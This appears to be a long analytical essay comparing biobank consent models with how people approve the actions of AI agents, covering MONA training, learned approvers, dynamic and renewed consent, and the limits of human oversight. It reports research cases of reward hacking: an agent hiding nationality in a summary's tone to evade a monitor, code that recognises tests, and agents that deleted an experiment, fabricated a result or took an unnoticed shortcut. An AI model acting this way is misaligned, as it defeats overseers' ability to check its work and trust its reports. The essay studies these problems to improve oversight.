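People usually forecast better when they can see results, but MONA has to keep the results of the agent's own actions out of the forecasts. As a compromise, Farquhar and colleagues passed each summary in the loan environment to a fixed copy of the model, let it make the loan decision, and used the outcome as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone, which the monitor missed but the fixed model responded to. Short-sighted training didn't help, because the approval itself rewarded the hack.

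Farquhar and colleagues order the ways of producing approval by how much each depends on outcomes. In the safest, the approver asks whether the step would help them finish the task themselves, which limits the agent to plans the approver could carry out. A looser standard is whether the approver can see why the step would help the agent. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be the right choice in many cases, because judging a plan is easier than producing one. An approver who relied more on outcomes might consult a prediction market, but traders could notice the hidden nationality, predict a high score, and drive up the approval without anyone explaining why. At the far end, the approver watches the whole task in the real world and scores the step by the result, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

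Users should still look at consequences when they can, for example by running a plan on a copy of the database before approving it. The danger arises in training, where over thousands of attempts the agent adapts to whatever the simulation rewards, including its flaws.

Someone also has to supply many forecasts. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) argues that people can't check runs of hundreds of steps or keep up with the number of runs agents now produce. In practice, AI models would have to do most of the approving.

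Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, tried a simple version of this. He first checked the data that Farquhar and colleagues had released. In those data, the ordinary agent hacked in 91.5% of cases and the MONA agent in none, and the MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. The check confirmed the published contrast without repeating the training.

The MONA agent in those data was trained with approval based on a calculation of the ideal behaviour, which no real approver could provide. Heath replaced this with classifiers trained on examples to estimate whether a step belonged to the intended behaviour or to the hack. His best agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. Most configurations were run only once, and training lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. As Heath acknowledges, an agent that usually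 fails has little opportunity to cheat, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. It is unclear whether longer training would bring back the competence, the hacking or both.

The agent can also make a forecast wrong. MONA removes the benefit of setting up a trick for later, but the agent still gains by making the present step look better than it is. Approvers could ask it to explain each step, which might reveal merit they would otherwise miss. Farquhar and colleagues allow such explanations but warn that they can make hacks within a single step more likely. The agent's account of its plan may also be inaccurate.

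An agent can hack its reward within one step without deceiving anyone. In the coding environment, it could write code that recognized each test and returned the expected answer. MONA does nothing to prevent this, so developers must choose steps small enough for the approver to judge and too small to do unacceptable harm. Using smaller steps means scoring more of them, and developers may struggle to know what size is small enough for a very capable agent.

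Even good judgments from approvers in training may not help the person who later uses the agent. If expert programmers supply the forecasts, the agent learns to take steps that make sense to them. The user with the booking system still can't tell whether to rename a database column. Developers could train with approvers who resemble the eventual users, but the agent would then have to avoid sound steps whose value a novice wouldn't see.

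### The cost in capability

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and looked like a blunder but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say that an agent trained with MONA would have found this "Move 37" difficult, if not impossible, to learn, because nobody could have foreseen its value. Specific consent has a similar drawback, since it rules out research that nobody had planned when the donor signed. This drawback is unusually hard to justify in Go, where the rules define winning exactly and a strange move that wins is a good move. Tests define success less exactly for software such as a booking system, which can pass every test and still be broken.

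Developers can choose a horizon between one step and unlimited foresight, letting rewards flow back over a few steps and relying on approval for anything further ahead. In Camera Dropbox, a somewhat longer horizon made up for poor forecasts, but the hack returned when the horizon was too long. When blocking the camera took more boxes, the hack needed a longer plan, so the range of safe horizons widened. Outside a toy environment, nobody knows how many steps the shortest serious hack takes, so developers would have to guess cautiously.

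For the agents of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended better monitoring first, not MONA, because they considered the agents too weak and the stakes too low to justify MONA's drawbacks. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitor to catch them all. Ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it, which they compared to breeding resistant bacteria with a weak antibiotic.

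The low-stakes argument looks weaker now. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes two runs that passed their final checks despite serious harm by the agents. One had deleted the only copy of an experiment to free disk space, and the other had made up a result instead of computing it. An approver who looked at the deletion could have objected without knowing how the task would end, but the invented result might have been harder to spot.

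Competition pushes developers toward training on outcomes instead. Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, trained a fairly small model to carry out everyday tasks across apps, and rewarded it only when it passed every check at the end. In February 2026 it topped the public leaderboard for AppWorld, a benchmark of such tasks, with 86.9% on the standard test set. Pu and colleagues argue that scores for individual steps are imperfect proxies and pull an agent away from the real goal. An approver's forecasts are imperfect proxies too, but so are final checks that miss a deleted experiment. They didn't compare their method with MONA, so their result shows how well training on outcomes can work, but not how far MONA falls behind it.

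*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, finds that training increasingly relies on models that score intermediate steps. But step scores alone don't give MONA's protection. The ordinary agents in the coding and loan environments also had them but learned to hack because later rewards still reinforced earlier steps. *The Horizon Gap* also warns that the tools for training and evaluating these agents share assumptions about what counts as progress, so a step wrongly scored as progress in training may well be wrongly scored in evaluation too.

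A developer who adopts MONA may therefore look worse than competitors even when its agent is better. In the coding environment, the hacking agent had the higher measured score, so a customer choosing by that score would have picked it. Only the held-back tests showed that its code was worse.

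## The view that approval can be given to a system of governance

A user who can't judge an agent's steps may still be able to judge the arrangements that govern them: who checks them, what rules the checker follows and how to stop the work. On this view, a person can validly approve those arrangements without knowing how the individual decisions will turn out.

*Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance* (Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord, 2015) argues that a biobank donor who signs a broad consent form agrees to accept the decisions of a described system of governance. Bioethicists have since proposed the same model for organoids, tiny organ-like structures grown from donated tissue, because it lets the rules change as ethical requirements change.

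### Agreeing to who decides

Like the strict view, this view relies on O'Neill's point that people consent to an act under a certain description. One such description is "using my blood in any health study that this committee approves under these rules". It names no particular study, but a donor can understand it on the day she signs. She can't know which studies the committee will approve, but she can find out who sits on it and what it may not approve.

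People often give this kind of approval. *Authority and the Future of Consent in Population-Level Biomedical Research* (Sheehan, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of asking a friend to order for you in a restaurant. The diner doesn't need to see the menu, but she should know how her friend will choose, what values will guide the choice and what the friend is trying to achieve. Mark Sheehan calls the belief that only specific consent can be informed "the fallacy of specific consent". He and his colleagues add that marriage commits people to an uncertain future, and nobody thinks this takes away their autonomy.

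The restaurant example shows that letting someone else decide can be an autonomous choice, but also that such choices have unstated limits. A diner who said "anything you like" can still fairly complain if her friend knows she is allergic to nuts and orders a peanut curry. The diner can also rely on her friend's goodwill, because the friend is trying to please her, but a donor needs safeguards because a biobank has to weigh the donor's interests against those of future patients and of researchers who want the samples. Marriage is a worse comparison, since spouses usually go on deciding things together, which is closer to dynamic consent.

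A better argument for the view rests on the risks to the donor rather than on analogies. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* says that once the blood is stored, the main dangers to the donor are that someone leaks or steals her information, or that researchers use her sample in a way that offends her values. The chance of a leak depends mostly on the biobank's practices and changes little from one study to the next, so the donor learns little about her largest risk from a form that describes a single study in detail. Asking only once also lets the biobank spend more on explaining things face to face.

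If this is right, consent to governance can be better informed than specific consent, at least about leaks. Similarly, whether an AI agent's bad command destroys a customer database depends heavily on what the agent can access and whether anyone kept a backup, and a user can learn both without being able to read the command. The argument is weaker when the risk is that a study will offend the donor's values, because that depends on the study itself.

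### Who should set the terms

Sheehan and colleagues argued against two proposals for giving donors more control, dynamic consent and meta-consent. Under meta-consent, people choose in advance how they want researchers to ask them about different kinds of research. Both proposals let donors choose broad consent, so their supporters can hardly think broad consent is unethical. The remaining dispute is over who has the authority to decide which choices donors get.

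An airline passenger chooses whether to fly, but can't redirect the plane or get off once it starts to taxi. A volunteer on an overseas aid programme chooses whether to join, but the organizers decide what the programme does, because people who need the aid would suffer if volunteers kept changing their minds. Customers in a sandwich shop choose every filling, as they should, because they know best what they want to eat.

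Sheehan and colleagues think research is most like the aid programme, because it takes expertise to design and participants who change their terms midway can spoil results that future patients need. In their view, researchers and a governance body should therefore design the offer, and the donor should accept or decline it, with a right to withdraw on terms set in advance.

This argument is convincing about study design but much less so about values. Expertise in genetics doesn't qualify anyone to decide whether a donor should mind a study of intelligence; the donor is the authority on that. Sheehan and colleagues do want researchers to gather evidence about what participants wish, but they say it is valuable as a means of designing research that people will join. That gives a biobank little reason to listen to a few donors who object strongly if plenty of others will sign. A donor also differs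 from the airline passenger, who knows where the plane is going, because she doesn't know which studies will use her sample.

Another objection is that research changes too unpredictably for one consent to cover it. Biobanks didn't anticipate sequencing the whole genome of every sample, or large drug companies investing in collections that began with public money. Sheehan and colleagues reply that a biobank with broad consent can still contact donors again, and that its governance body can ask for fresh consent in special circumstances, such as a change in who gets access to the data. But the people who want the change may also be the ones who judge whether it is big enough to ask donors about. The whole proposal therefore depends on the governance body being independent and including patients and members of the public, as Sheehan and colleagues want.

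A system of governance needs public trust as well as official authority. In *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, Thompson and McNamee (2017) discuss care.data, a project for population-wide use of health data that failed in large part because the public didn't accept it. They conclude that legislation can't create that acceptance.

The argument about authority applies to some AI agents more than others. A user's own booking system is like the sandwich shop. The code is his, so he should decide how often the agent interrupts him. A shared computing cluster is more like the plane. Whoever runs it can reasonably set limits that no single user may loosen, because other users would bear the damage.

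### What keeps broad consent from becoming blanket consent

Thompson and McNamee call blanket consent a "carte blanche", and it can be voluntary without being informed. Consent to governance would be no better if "governance" meant whatever the biobank later decided. Defenders of this view therefore need to say what donors get in return for giving up the choice of studies.

The first thing the participant gets is a limit on what the research may be for. A recital in the GDPR, the European Union's main data protection law, lets people consent to "certain areas of scientific research". *Broad consent under the GDPR* (Hallinan, 2020) describes how official guidance in 2017 seemed to withdraw much of this permission by treating broad descriptions of purpose as an exception and favouring further consents as a project progressed.

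The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which interprets the law, has since been more accommodating. Its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), published for consultation, accept broad consent but rule out "scientific research" as a sufficient description. Researchers can name a field, such as oncology, or an expected outcome, such as better treatments through genetic research. The second example would exclude few genetic studies of disease, so the limit is less strict than it sounds. In another example, a network of hospitals lists the medical disciplines that the consent covers. When it adds a discipline, it asks patients whether they agree to that too.

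Someone also has to check each study against the limit. The EDPB wants researchers to consider, before a project starts, whether it falls within the consent and whether donors would reasonably expect it. If a study is in the named field but would still surprise donors, the researchers should ask them. The draft suggests an oversight body that might include a representative of the participants, but it leaves researchers to assess whether they need one. This body would give opinions and have no veto.

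*Broad consent for biobanks is best – provided it is also deep* takes a stricter view. Part of the depth it requires is a compulsory review that checks only whether a study falls within what the donors agreed to. An ordinary ethics review can find a study safe and worthwhile without settling that. Reviewers can judge it only if the consent form states the core values that will guide decisions and the kinds of research it excludes.

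Suppose a donor agrees to cancer research assuming it won't involve cloning human tissue, and cloning later becomes an important technique in the field. If the consent form mentions only "cancer research", a study that uses cloning can go ahead. Excluding cloning on the form would prevent this, but it would also block some studies that donors would have gladly approved if asked. *Broad consent for biobanks is best* accepts that loss. It also concedes that reviewers will sometimes misjudge what a particular donor would accept, and a donor whose objection nobody thought to list remains unprotected.

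The rest of what makes consent deep is keeping donors informed. The EDPB would have researchers publish details of each project and offer something like a newsletter to donors who want one. Under deep consent, the biobank reports to every living, competent donor at fixed intervals, perhaps once a year, and the consent is valid only while the reports continue. Because donors can throw the reports away, they are less of a burden than repeated requests for a decision, though some donors might still tire of them and leave.

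Information matters largely because donors can withdraw. Thompson and McNamee point out that the right to withdraw is useful only to people who know what research is going on, and that it is hard to exercise once a biobank has made the data anonymous and linked them to other records. Under the EDPB's draft, withdrawal stops further use based on the consent but leaves earlier use lawful.

### The same conditions for AI agents

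Each of these conditions has a rough counterpart in the oversight of AI agents.

| Condition | In a biobank | For an AI agent | What the approver should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited purpose | A named field or aim, with exclusions | A standing permission | What it allows, including the worst case |
| Stated values | The biobank's protocol and guiding values | The developer's written rules of conduct for its models | What the agent should do when instructions run out |
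| Review of each use | A committee that checks each study | An automated check on each action | What it looks for, what it can't see and how often it is wrong |
| Oversight of the system | An independent oversight body | Outside assessors | Who chose them, what they can inspect and who must act on their findings |
| Continuing information | Project lists and regular reports | A log or summary of actions | Where to find it and how soon it appears |
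| Withdrawal | An end to future use | A power to stop the agent | How to use it and what it can't undo |

Today's standing permissions are the poorest match. A rule that matches the text of a command limits which tools an agent can use, but not what it may use them for. A permission closer to the EDPB's idea would read: "Change the booking code so that refunds work. Use the copy of the database. Don't contact customers or move money." A text filter can't apply that permission, so a person or a model has to interpret it, and the limit depends on how well they do so.

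Anthropic and OpenAI both publish written rules of conduct, which describe how their models should behave. These rules partly serve the same purpose as the core values in a deep consent form, since they guide decisions that nobody planned for. But the developer can rewrite them, and a user who accepted the arrangement has accepted only the version in force at the time. The rules also describe the behavior the developer wants, which training may not have produced.

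The automated check is the closest equivalent to an ethics committee, though it reviews single actions instead of whole studies, and does so far more often. Developers could borrow the idea of a separate review of scope, because whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorized it are different questions. An agent might tidy a colleague's folder without permission and do no harm, or it might have clear permission to run a command that would wipe out a week's work. The classifier that treated a request to clean up as permission to force-push shows how easily a check can recognize the danger and still get the permission wrong.

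The reviewer's independence is harder to copy. Anthropic and OpenAI each supply both the agent and the model that reviews its actions. Even a reviewer that is never given the agent's explanations may miss the same problems as the agent, and each company has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions.

Outside assessors can supply some of the missing independence by testing the models and inspecting the safeguards. They don't see the user's plan, so they can't judge whether a particular step is within bounds. Their job is more like auditing an ethics committee than sitting on one. They also protect the user less if the company is free to ignore their findings.

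The power to stop an agent resembles a donor's power to withdraw. Either can be used too late, but the risk is greater with an agent. A donor who reads about a planned study in a yearly report may have months to object. An agent can send a hundred emails before the user opens the log, and the user can't unsend them. More of the protection therefore has to come before the agent acts, from the limits and the check.

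### What the approver has to understand

Consent to governance still requires understanding, as the title of a later commentary, *Understanding (in) Consent for Governance* by Lensink, Boers and colleagues (2019), suggests. As a modest minimum, the EDPB says donors should understand that researchers will use their data in projects within the area described to them. Sheehan and colleagues ask that donors understand what broad consent is and how much is at stake in taking part.

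For the user with the booking system, this means knowing that somebody or something else will decide about each step, what limits apply to those decisions, and roughly how badly things could go. He doesn't need to know what renaming a column does. But if he believes the classifier tests whether the refund code works, he has misunderstood the arrangement, because the classifier checks for dangerous or unauthorized actions and will let a useless but harmless program through. A fair test of his understanding is whether he can describe one action the system would block and one mistake it would miss. Describing the mistake is harder and gives better evidence that he has understood.

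The arrangement is often easier to understand than the action. Someone who couldn't read the commands could still understand "a second model blocks commands that would delete shared data," but wouldn't know from that how well the check works. The diner has presumably eaten with her friend before. A user has no such history with a new model and can't examine it, so he needs published error rates or an assessment from someone he has reason to trust.

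Somebody has to pass that knowledge on. Thompson and McNamee worry that only a few people may understand a biobank's systems and risks, and that they may not be the people who explain participation to donors. The same can happen with an AI agent if the engineers have studied the classifier's mistakes but the user sees only a menu of modes. A user who approves based on the menu knows who decides but has little idea whether to trust the decisions.

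### Whether this is only a convenient retreat

The history of broad consent gives some support to critics who call it merely pragmatic. According to *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, broad consent was attractive because it reduced the need to ask for consent again, but this also made people doubt that it respects autonomy.

People can freely accept an arrangement that is also convenient for the biobank, so the biobank's motive doesn't settle the matter. How the biobank acts when the terms become a burden is better evidence. Deep consent does well by this standard, at least on paper, because it blocks some valuable studies and makes the consent depend on reports that cost money to send. If a biobank reinterprets its limits whenever a promising study comes along, the critics are right about that biobank.

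Sheehan and colleagues make their position harder to defend by adding that autonomy is one value among several, and that some uses of data may be beneficial enough to outweigh the need for any consent. They may be right, but this is an argument for doing without consent, and a biobank that relies on it shouldn't also cite the donor's signature as justification.

Another objection is that the consent, though valid, is not enough. *Organoid biobanking, autonomy and the limits of consent* argues that a biobank that takes autonomy seriously must respect the donor's authentic choices, which demands more than valid consent when she donates her tissue. Lensink, Jongsma and colleagues, in *Better governance starts with better words*, report growing calls for arrangements between donors and biobanks that continue after the consent. Defenders of deep consent can accept much of this, because they already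 count the later reviews and reports as part of what the donor agreed to. The objection does apply to any biobank that treats the signature as the end of its duties. Thompson and McNamee, drawing on Manson and O'Neill, call such consent a "talisman".

The charge of convenience is harder to answer for AI agents. Automated checks appeal to users largely because they spare them many interruptions, and there is nothing wrong with that. But consent to governance, as Sheehan and colleagues describe it, requires that somebody showed the person an arrangement and that the person could turn it down. A default setting such as auto mode doesn't meet the first condition by itself. Developers could fix this fairly easily by having the agent, the first time it starts, show what the check blocks and what kinds of mistake it misses, and then have the user choose. A developer that skips this step may still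 have made its users safer, but it can't fairly answer a complaint about a deleted file by saying that the user agreed to the system that allowed it.

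## The view that approval must be renewed

A donor can understand how a biobank is governed when she signs and still object, twenty years later, to what researchers do with her records, even if the biobank has kept every promise it made. Her life, the science and the risks have all changed since she agreed. On this view, no single approval can cover a future that keeps changing, so someone has to ask for approval again.

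### Consent with no end date

Rothstein, Rajasekaran and Dove (2025), in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research*, describe a 25-year-old who gives a biobank a blood sample and lets researchers read all present and future health records. The donor is healthy and has nothing embarrassing on file, so giving permission seems to carry little risk. Over the years the records come to include mental illness, drug use or domestic violence. The donor might well refuse if asked again, but usually nobody asks, and few people remember a form they signed decades ago.

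United States rules require researchers to state how long they may use the material, but the period can be indefinite. Researchers can also write "none" for the expiry date on the separate authorization for health records.

Donors can still withdraw, but Rothstein and colleagues think this right protects them very little unless someone reminds them they have it, because they have to remember consenting and then take the first step. They cite the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of research ethics, which places responsibility for protecting participants on researchers and never on the participants.

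Consent differs from a promise in a way that strengthens the case for renewal. A promise still binds someone who has changed her mind, but a donor may withdraw consent whenever she likes. If her consent still has force after twenty years, it is because she hasn't withdrawn it. Researchers can infer something about what she wants from her silence only if she knows there is consent to withdraw.

A defender of one-time consent could reply that the donor agreed to the use of her future records and, since everyone knows that health can get worse, accepted that risk. That probably means the researchers haven't wronged her so far, but it gives them no reason to avoid asking her now, when they can do so by email.

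Standing rules for AI agents create the same problem. A user who lets an agent run any Python command in a new, empty project risks very little. A year later the project may hold real customer records, and the rule still applies.

Rothstein and colleagues want US privacy rules to set a fixed term, such as five years, on access to identifiable future records. They expect researchers to object that some donors will be impossible to find and that others will refuse to renew. They answer that if a donor can't be found, researchers keep the sample and older records and lose only the newer ones. If a donor refuses, the study loses some value, but participants have always had the right to stop.

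But a fixed five-year term takes no account of when sensitive information enters the record. If the 25-year-old gets treatment for addiction at 26, researchers can read about it for four years before anyone asks the donor to renew consent. If the biobank has lost touch with the donor by then, that record stays available. Rothstein and colleagues also discuss letting patients set aside sensitive categories, such as mental health, which researchers could open only with extra consent. This would protect the donor from the first day, but it has had little support in the United States.

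The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation on sharing electronic health data, sets a different kind of time limit. Researchers must get a data permit from a public body, and it lasts ten years at most. They can extend it once, for up to ten more years, if they justify the extension a month before the permit expires. The data must be deleted within six months of expiry from the secure system where researchers use it. The regulation entered into force in March 2025 and starts to apply in March 2027, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2025/327* (2025).

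The expiry date means an official has to reconsider how the data is governed, but nobody has to ask the patient to renew their agreement.

### Dynamic consent

In *Dynamic consent*, Kaye, Whitley and colleagues (2014) proposed keeping the donor's agreement open through a website or app. The donor logs in to a personal page that shows how researchers are using her samples, what they have found and which new studies need participants. She can choose how often and in what form the biobank contacts her.

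She can also change the consent itself. She might agree to a wide range of research, ask to decide case by case, or set different rules for different kinds of study. If she objects to one project, she can refuse it without leaving the biobank. She can pause her participation during an illness.

Software attaches a machine-readable record of the participant's choices to her data, so that a laboratory receiving the data knows the limits. Developers could do the same for an AI agent that hands part of a job to another agent, which may otherwise have no way of knowing what the user ruled out.

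An open channel to donors can help the biobank too. In 2013 a Swedish regulator temporarily suspended LifeGene, a large biobank, because it thought LifeGene's broad consent wouldn't satisfy forthcoming rules (Budin-Ljøsne, Teare and colleagues, *Dynamic Consent*, 2017). A biobank that can reach its donors online can ask for new consent far more cheaply than one that has only paper forms.

Critics worried that dynamic consent would tire donors with endless requests. Kaye and colleagues reply that donors can choose broad consent with no updates. This answers the critics, but a 25-year-old who picks that setting and forgets about it is in the same position as the donor who signed a paper form. The setting needs an expiry date, even a distant one.

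More choice can also burden donors. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues warn that donors shouldn't have to take responsibility for questions they can't properly assess, such as which ways of sharing data over many years are acceptable. They also report that people who enrol electronically have been less diverse in ethnicity and education than those who enrol by other means. A biobank that relied on the website alone might therefore mostly renew the consent of the people it already serves best.

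### Demonstrated consent

*Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI* proposes a system that would show donors what has happened to their samples. A donor first gives broad consent, with any exclusions she wants. The biobank then creates a digital token for her sample on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. When a researcher requests the sample, a program checks the request against her preferences, and each use adds an entry to the record.

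Few donors could understand the study protocols behind those entries, so a language model would explain them. It would retrieve the relevant documents, answer the donor's questions in language that suits her, and test her understanding. She could then change her preferences or withdraw from a planned study. The proposal did not include a working prototype.

Donors would never have to log in. The proposal presents this as an advantage, because too many choices can discourage people from deciding. But even a perfect record doesn't help a donor who has forgotten it exists. Rothstein and colleagues make the same point about the right to withdraw. Donors could arrange to be asked at set intervals, but only if they thought to do so. It would be better if the system also contacted a donor when a planned study was closely related to something she had said she cared about.

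Volunteers in the Personal Genome Project at Harvard make their genomes and health data public. Budin-Ljøsne and colleagues describe how applicants must pass an online exam on their understanding of the risks before they can consent. A conversation with a language model might uncover misunderstandings that a fixed exam misses. But if the same model explains the study and marks the answers, it may mark its own mistakes as correct when the donor repeats them. Someone other than that model should write the questions and check the answers.

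### Three triggers for asking again

Asking people again about every small change would be pointless and might tire them, so there has to be some rule about when to ask. Wallace, Gourna and colleagues (2015), in *Respecting Autonomy Over Time*, reviewed the official guidance and found it vague. The US office that oversees research on people at least names three triggers: a substantial period has passed, the study's design has changed, or its risks have changed.

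Elapsed time is the easiest trigger to automate, since it needs only a calendar. But it is a proxy for changes that nobody is monitoring, so it often prompts a request when nothing has happened and misses what happened the day after the last request. It does have one advantage for the 25-year-old, which is that a routine letter every five years doesn't suggest that anything has happened. A biobank could instead watch the records and ask again whenever a sensitive diagnosis appeared, but a letter arriving a month after a breakdown would be alarming.

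A change in the plan is a better trigger for renewing approval when somebody can state what the plan was. Wallace and colleagues describe a US study of ageing that had to deposit its participants' data in a federal database. The original consent hadn't covered this, so an ethics board required the researchers to ask participants for consent again, and most agreed. Minor changes that add no risk don't need a new request.

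New knowledge of risk can call for a new request even when the plan hasn't changed. For example, researchers have shown that they can sometimes identify people from genetic data that carry no names, which gives a donor who relied on being anonymous good reason to reconsider. This trigger is the easiest to miss, because someone has to notice the finding and realize that it affects an old consent.

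The three triggers apply naturally to an agent that works for weeks. Suppose the owner of a booking firm asks an agent to clear a backlog of refunds, and on 1 June approves a ten-step plan for the next thirty days. In the first five steps, the agent copies the booking records, finds unpaid refunds, matches them to payments, removes duplicates and lists 800 customers with their email addresses and the amounts they are owed. In step six, it sends the list to the firm's accountant. It then waits for her corrections, pays the refunds, emails the customers and deletes the working copy.

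The agent reaches step six on 20 June. An automatic reply says the accountant is on leave and gives the address of an outside bookkeeping company. The agent proposes to send the list there.

On this view, approval must be renewed because the plan has changed. The thirty days aren't over, and nobody has learned of a new danger. The table compares this change with two other things that could happen to the same plan.

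| What happens | Trigger | What the approver should see |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a new recipient on 20 June | Change in the plan | The old and new recipients, the data involved, the reason, and what nobody can undo |
| The accountant stays the recipient, but the agent learns that someone has broken into her mailbox | New knowledge of risk | The evidence of the break-in, any data already in the mailbox, and safer ways to send the list |
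| The work is unfinished on 1 July | Elapsed time | What the agent has done, what remains, and which permissions would continue |

The owner has already agreed to send a refund list, so a prompt that said only "Send refund list?" would be useless. He needs to see that the recipient is now an outside company, and that its address came from an automatic email, which an attacker could have faked. He should also see that the list contains 800 people's names, email addresses and refund amounts, and that he can't get it back once it's sent. The prompt should offer alternatives, such as waiting for the accountant or replacing the names with booking numbers.

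He needs to look at step eight but doesn't need to reread the whole plan. The agent will pay refunds according to the corrections it receives, so the new recipient would influence who gets the firm's money. A prompt that showed only the changed step would leave out what may be the most serious consequence.

The agent shouldn't decide whether a new recipient matters. A simple program can compare the address with the one the owner approved and stop the agent if they differ. If the original plan had named the bookkeeping company as a substitute, the program would let the agent send the list there, because the owner would already have agreed to it. The program wouldn't detect that different people had started reading the mail at an approved address.

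### What withdrawal can't undo

Asking for approval again is useful only if the person can still change something. The right to withdraw comes from experiments on people's bodies, where the experiment ends when the participant leaves. *The evolution of withdrawal* (Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues, 2014) points out that withdrawing from a biobank can only prevent future uses.

UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal. A donor can stop further contact, stop access to new medical records as well, or stop all further use. If she chooses the last, the biobank destroys her samples but warns that it may not be able to trace every remnant. *Qualitative thematic analysis of consent forms used in cancer genome sequencing* found twenty forms under which researchers would destroy the samples but leave in place any data already in use. A COVID-19 biobank in Dublin, described in *Study protocol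 for the St James's Hospital, Tallaght University Hospital*, asks outside researchers to destroy unused samples and data but keeps using results from data they have already analysed.

Some of these limits are unavoidable, since nobody can remove a donor from a published average, but others are choices. Melham and colleagues report that HUNT, a Norwegian biobank, lets ongoing projects keep a withdrawn donor's de-identified data so that its partners can rely on finishing their work. Under the European Health Data Space, opting out doesn't affect permits that a public body has already issued. Someone who opts out the day after a ten-year permit begins could remain in that dataset for the full ten years. Such rules make the right to withdraw much weaker than it sounds, so donors should know about them before they sign.

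In the refund example, once the list is in the bookkeeping company's inbox, the owner can ask the company to delete it but can't make sure that it does. He can still cancel the payments in step eight, so a late refusal still has some use. But a review on 1 July would come eleven days too late to protect the 800 customers. When a step can't be undone and a lot depends on it, the agent should ask just before taking it, even if the owner approved the plan the day before.

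## The view that approval protects too little to rely on

Asking for approval just before an irreversible step helps only if the approver can tell when to say no, and sceptics think approvers of AI agents usually can't. Most sceptics still want agents to ask, but they argue that one person's yes or no can't make a system safe, and that relying on it makes that person easy to blame when something goes wrong.

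### What an overseer needs

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) sets four conditions for effective oversight of an agent. The overseer must know enough about what the agent can and can't do, see enough of what it is doing, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. Intervention depends on the other three conditions, but developers mostly provide for intervention because a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of the agent's work.

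The user with the booking system can press "no" and limit which folders the agent opens. But he does not understand databases and cannot see the firm's other programs, so he has no reason to refuse the step that renames the column.

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex carry out ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare fruit flies' speed with a light on and off. It should have averaged each fly's speed and then averaged across the flies. Instead, it used a single fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and the researchers at first counted the run as a success. They found the shortcut only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

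Another task was to label when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. The programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB counts from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the graph still looks plausible. The lead researcher could quickly spot bigger errors by checking that the lines for the left and right legs alternated, as they do when a fly walks, but a shift of one frame would pass that check.

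These scientists were experts, and no agent was waiting for their answer. An approver usually has less time and often knows less. However, the scientists were testing agents rather than answering permission prompts, so the fieldwork shows how hard an agent's mistakes can be to spot, but not how often approvers miss them.

Showing the approver everything wouldn't solve the problem. Passi and Singh describe an experiment in which five agents worked together to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. Better agents will make fewer mistakes, but Passi and Singh argue that a very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent.

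### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skill it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, go further and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As the agent takes over the work, the person practises it less and becomes worse at judging it. Answering many prompts also causes approval fatigue, a loss of attention. If developers then treat quick approvals as a sign of success and train on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which makes careless approval more likely.

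The evidence for these claims varies a good deal.

| Claim | Main evidence cited | What the evidence concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers engage only lightly with what coding agents produce | A study of software engineers | AI agents |
| Experienced developers trust a plan to match what the agent will do, and assume that code which passes its tests is correct | A study of developers who oversee coding agents | AI agents |
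| People who only monitor a system lose track of what it is doing | A 1995 study of automation, and a 2013 study of people supervising several unmanned vehicles | Older automation |
| Skills fade when a machine does the work | Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation", and an observational study of doctors who had used AI in colonoscopies | Older automation and medical AI |
| People think less when AI helps them | Brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | Chatbots |
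| Training on careless approvals makes agents better at winning them | An argument from related problems, with no direct test | Nothing measured yet |

The research on AI agents mostly concerns the shortcuts that approvers take now. The claim that approvers catch less over time comes from research on older machines and other AI tools. Mitchell and colleagues cite no study that tests it by following the approvers of AI agents for months.

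The older research is still relevant because it describes people who watch a machine that is nearly always right and must step in when it isn't. But fading skills are probably less damaging for approvers than for pilots, because a pilot who steps in has to fly the plane, while a user who refuses a prompt only has to stop the agent. The user still has to notice that something is wrong.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorize. They argue that keeping track of a plan while it runs is much harder than judging a document. That is a fair point about difficulty, but it doesn't show that people can't learn. A user who has lost a week's work to a delete command will probably, at least for a while,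 read later ones more carefully.

### Who takes the blame

When OpenAI launched an agent mode for ChatGPT in 2025, it told users "you're always in control", because the agent would ask before doing anything consequential. Passi and Singh object that this makes users responsible for a system that wasn't designed for them to oversee.

Ben Green had made a similar criticism of governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). He examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms, such as those that score how risky a person is, and found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required. Because officials assume that people can, the policies make faulty tools look acceptable. When a tool makes a mistake, the blame shifts from the agency that bought it and the company that sold it to the front-line worker who didn't overrule it.

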